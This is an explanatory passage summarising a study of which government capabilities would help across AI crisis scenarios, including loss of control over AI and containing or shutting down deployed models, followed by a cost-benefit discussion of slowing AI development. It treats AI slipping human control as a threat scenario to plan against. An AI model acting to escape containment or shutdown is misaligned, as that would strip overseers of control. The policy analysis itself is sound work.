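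Mengesha and colleagues ask which capabilities a government would need across many different crises. They consider four kinds of danger, which are loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each kind, they vary three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to produce eight scenarios. They then judge whether each capability, such as shutting down a deployed model, would be usable, effective and necessary in each scenario. A government can apply several decision rules to these judgements, such as favouring capabilities that help without causing serious harm, or considering only the worst scenarios.

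In a pilot, mobilising government institutions and working with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If this result held up, governments could start on both before agreeing how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system met it in 32%. Preparing only for human extinction added a short list of capabilities, all of them ways to contain AI models or the computers they run on.

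The pilot is weak evidence for any particular ranking, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. They did the rating themselves, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and rated each at most twice. They also had to choose the scenarios. They warn that 12 of the 15 scenarios American emergency planners once used were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Their own method avoids such a narrow focus, but when several scenarios fit a combination, they choose the most severe. They score a capability by the share of scenarios in which it helps, which gives every scenario equal weight and so produces the same ranking as assuming that all the scenarios are equally likely.

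The dispute over whether to slow AI down depends on the same judgements. The researchers who warned in September 2026 of an intelligence explosion wanted governments to develop ways to slow or stop risky research. The strongest argument for a slower pace is that losing control of AI may be irreversible, while most of its benefits would still be available a few years later. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, expect restrictions to increase the risk.

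With the original payoffs, delay has a higher expected value than safeguards only if the runaway future is more than about 44% likely. If all the losses in that future were ten times larger, the threshold would fall to about 8%. But if a delay did no more than safeguards to limit the damage, perhaps because rivals carried on, safeguards would be at least as good in every future, and no probability of disaster would justify the delay. Advocates of a slowdown therefore need evidence that the extra time would make AI safer, as well as evidence that AI is dangerous. Critics need evidence that safeguards would work without a slowdown, since doubts about the probability of catastrophe don't show that they would.
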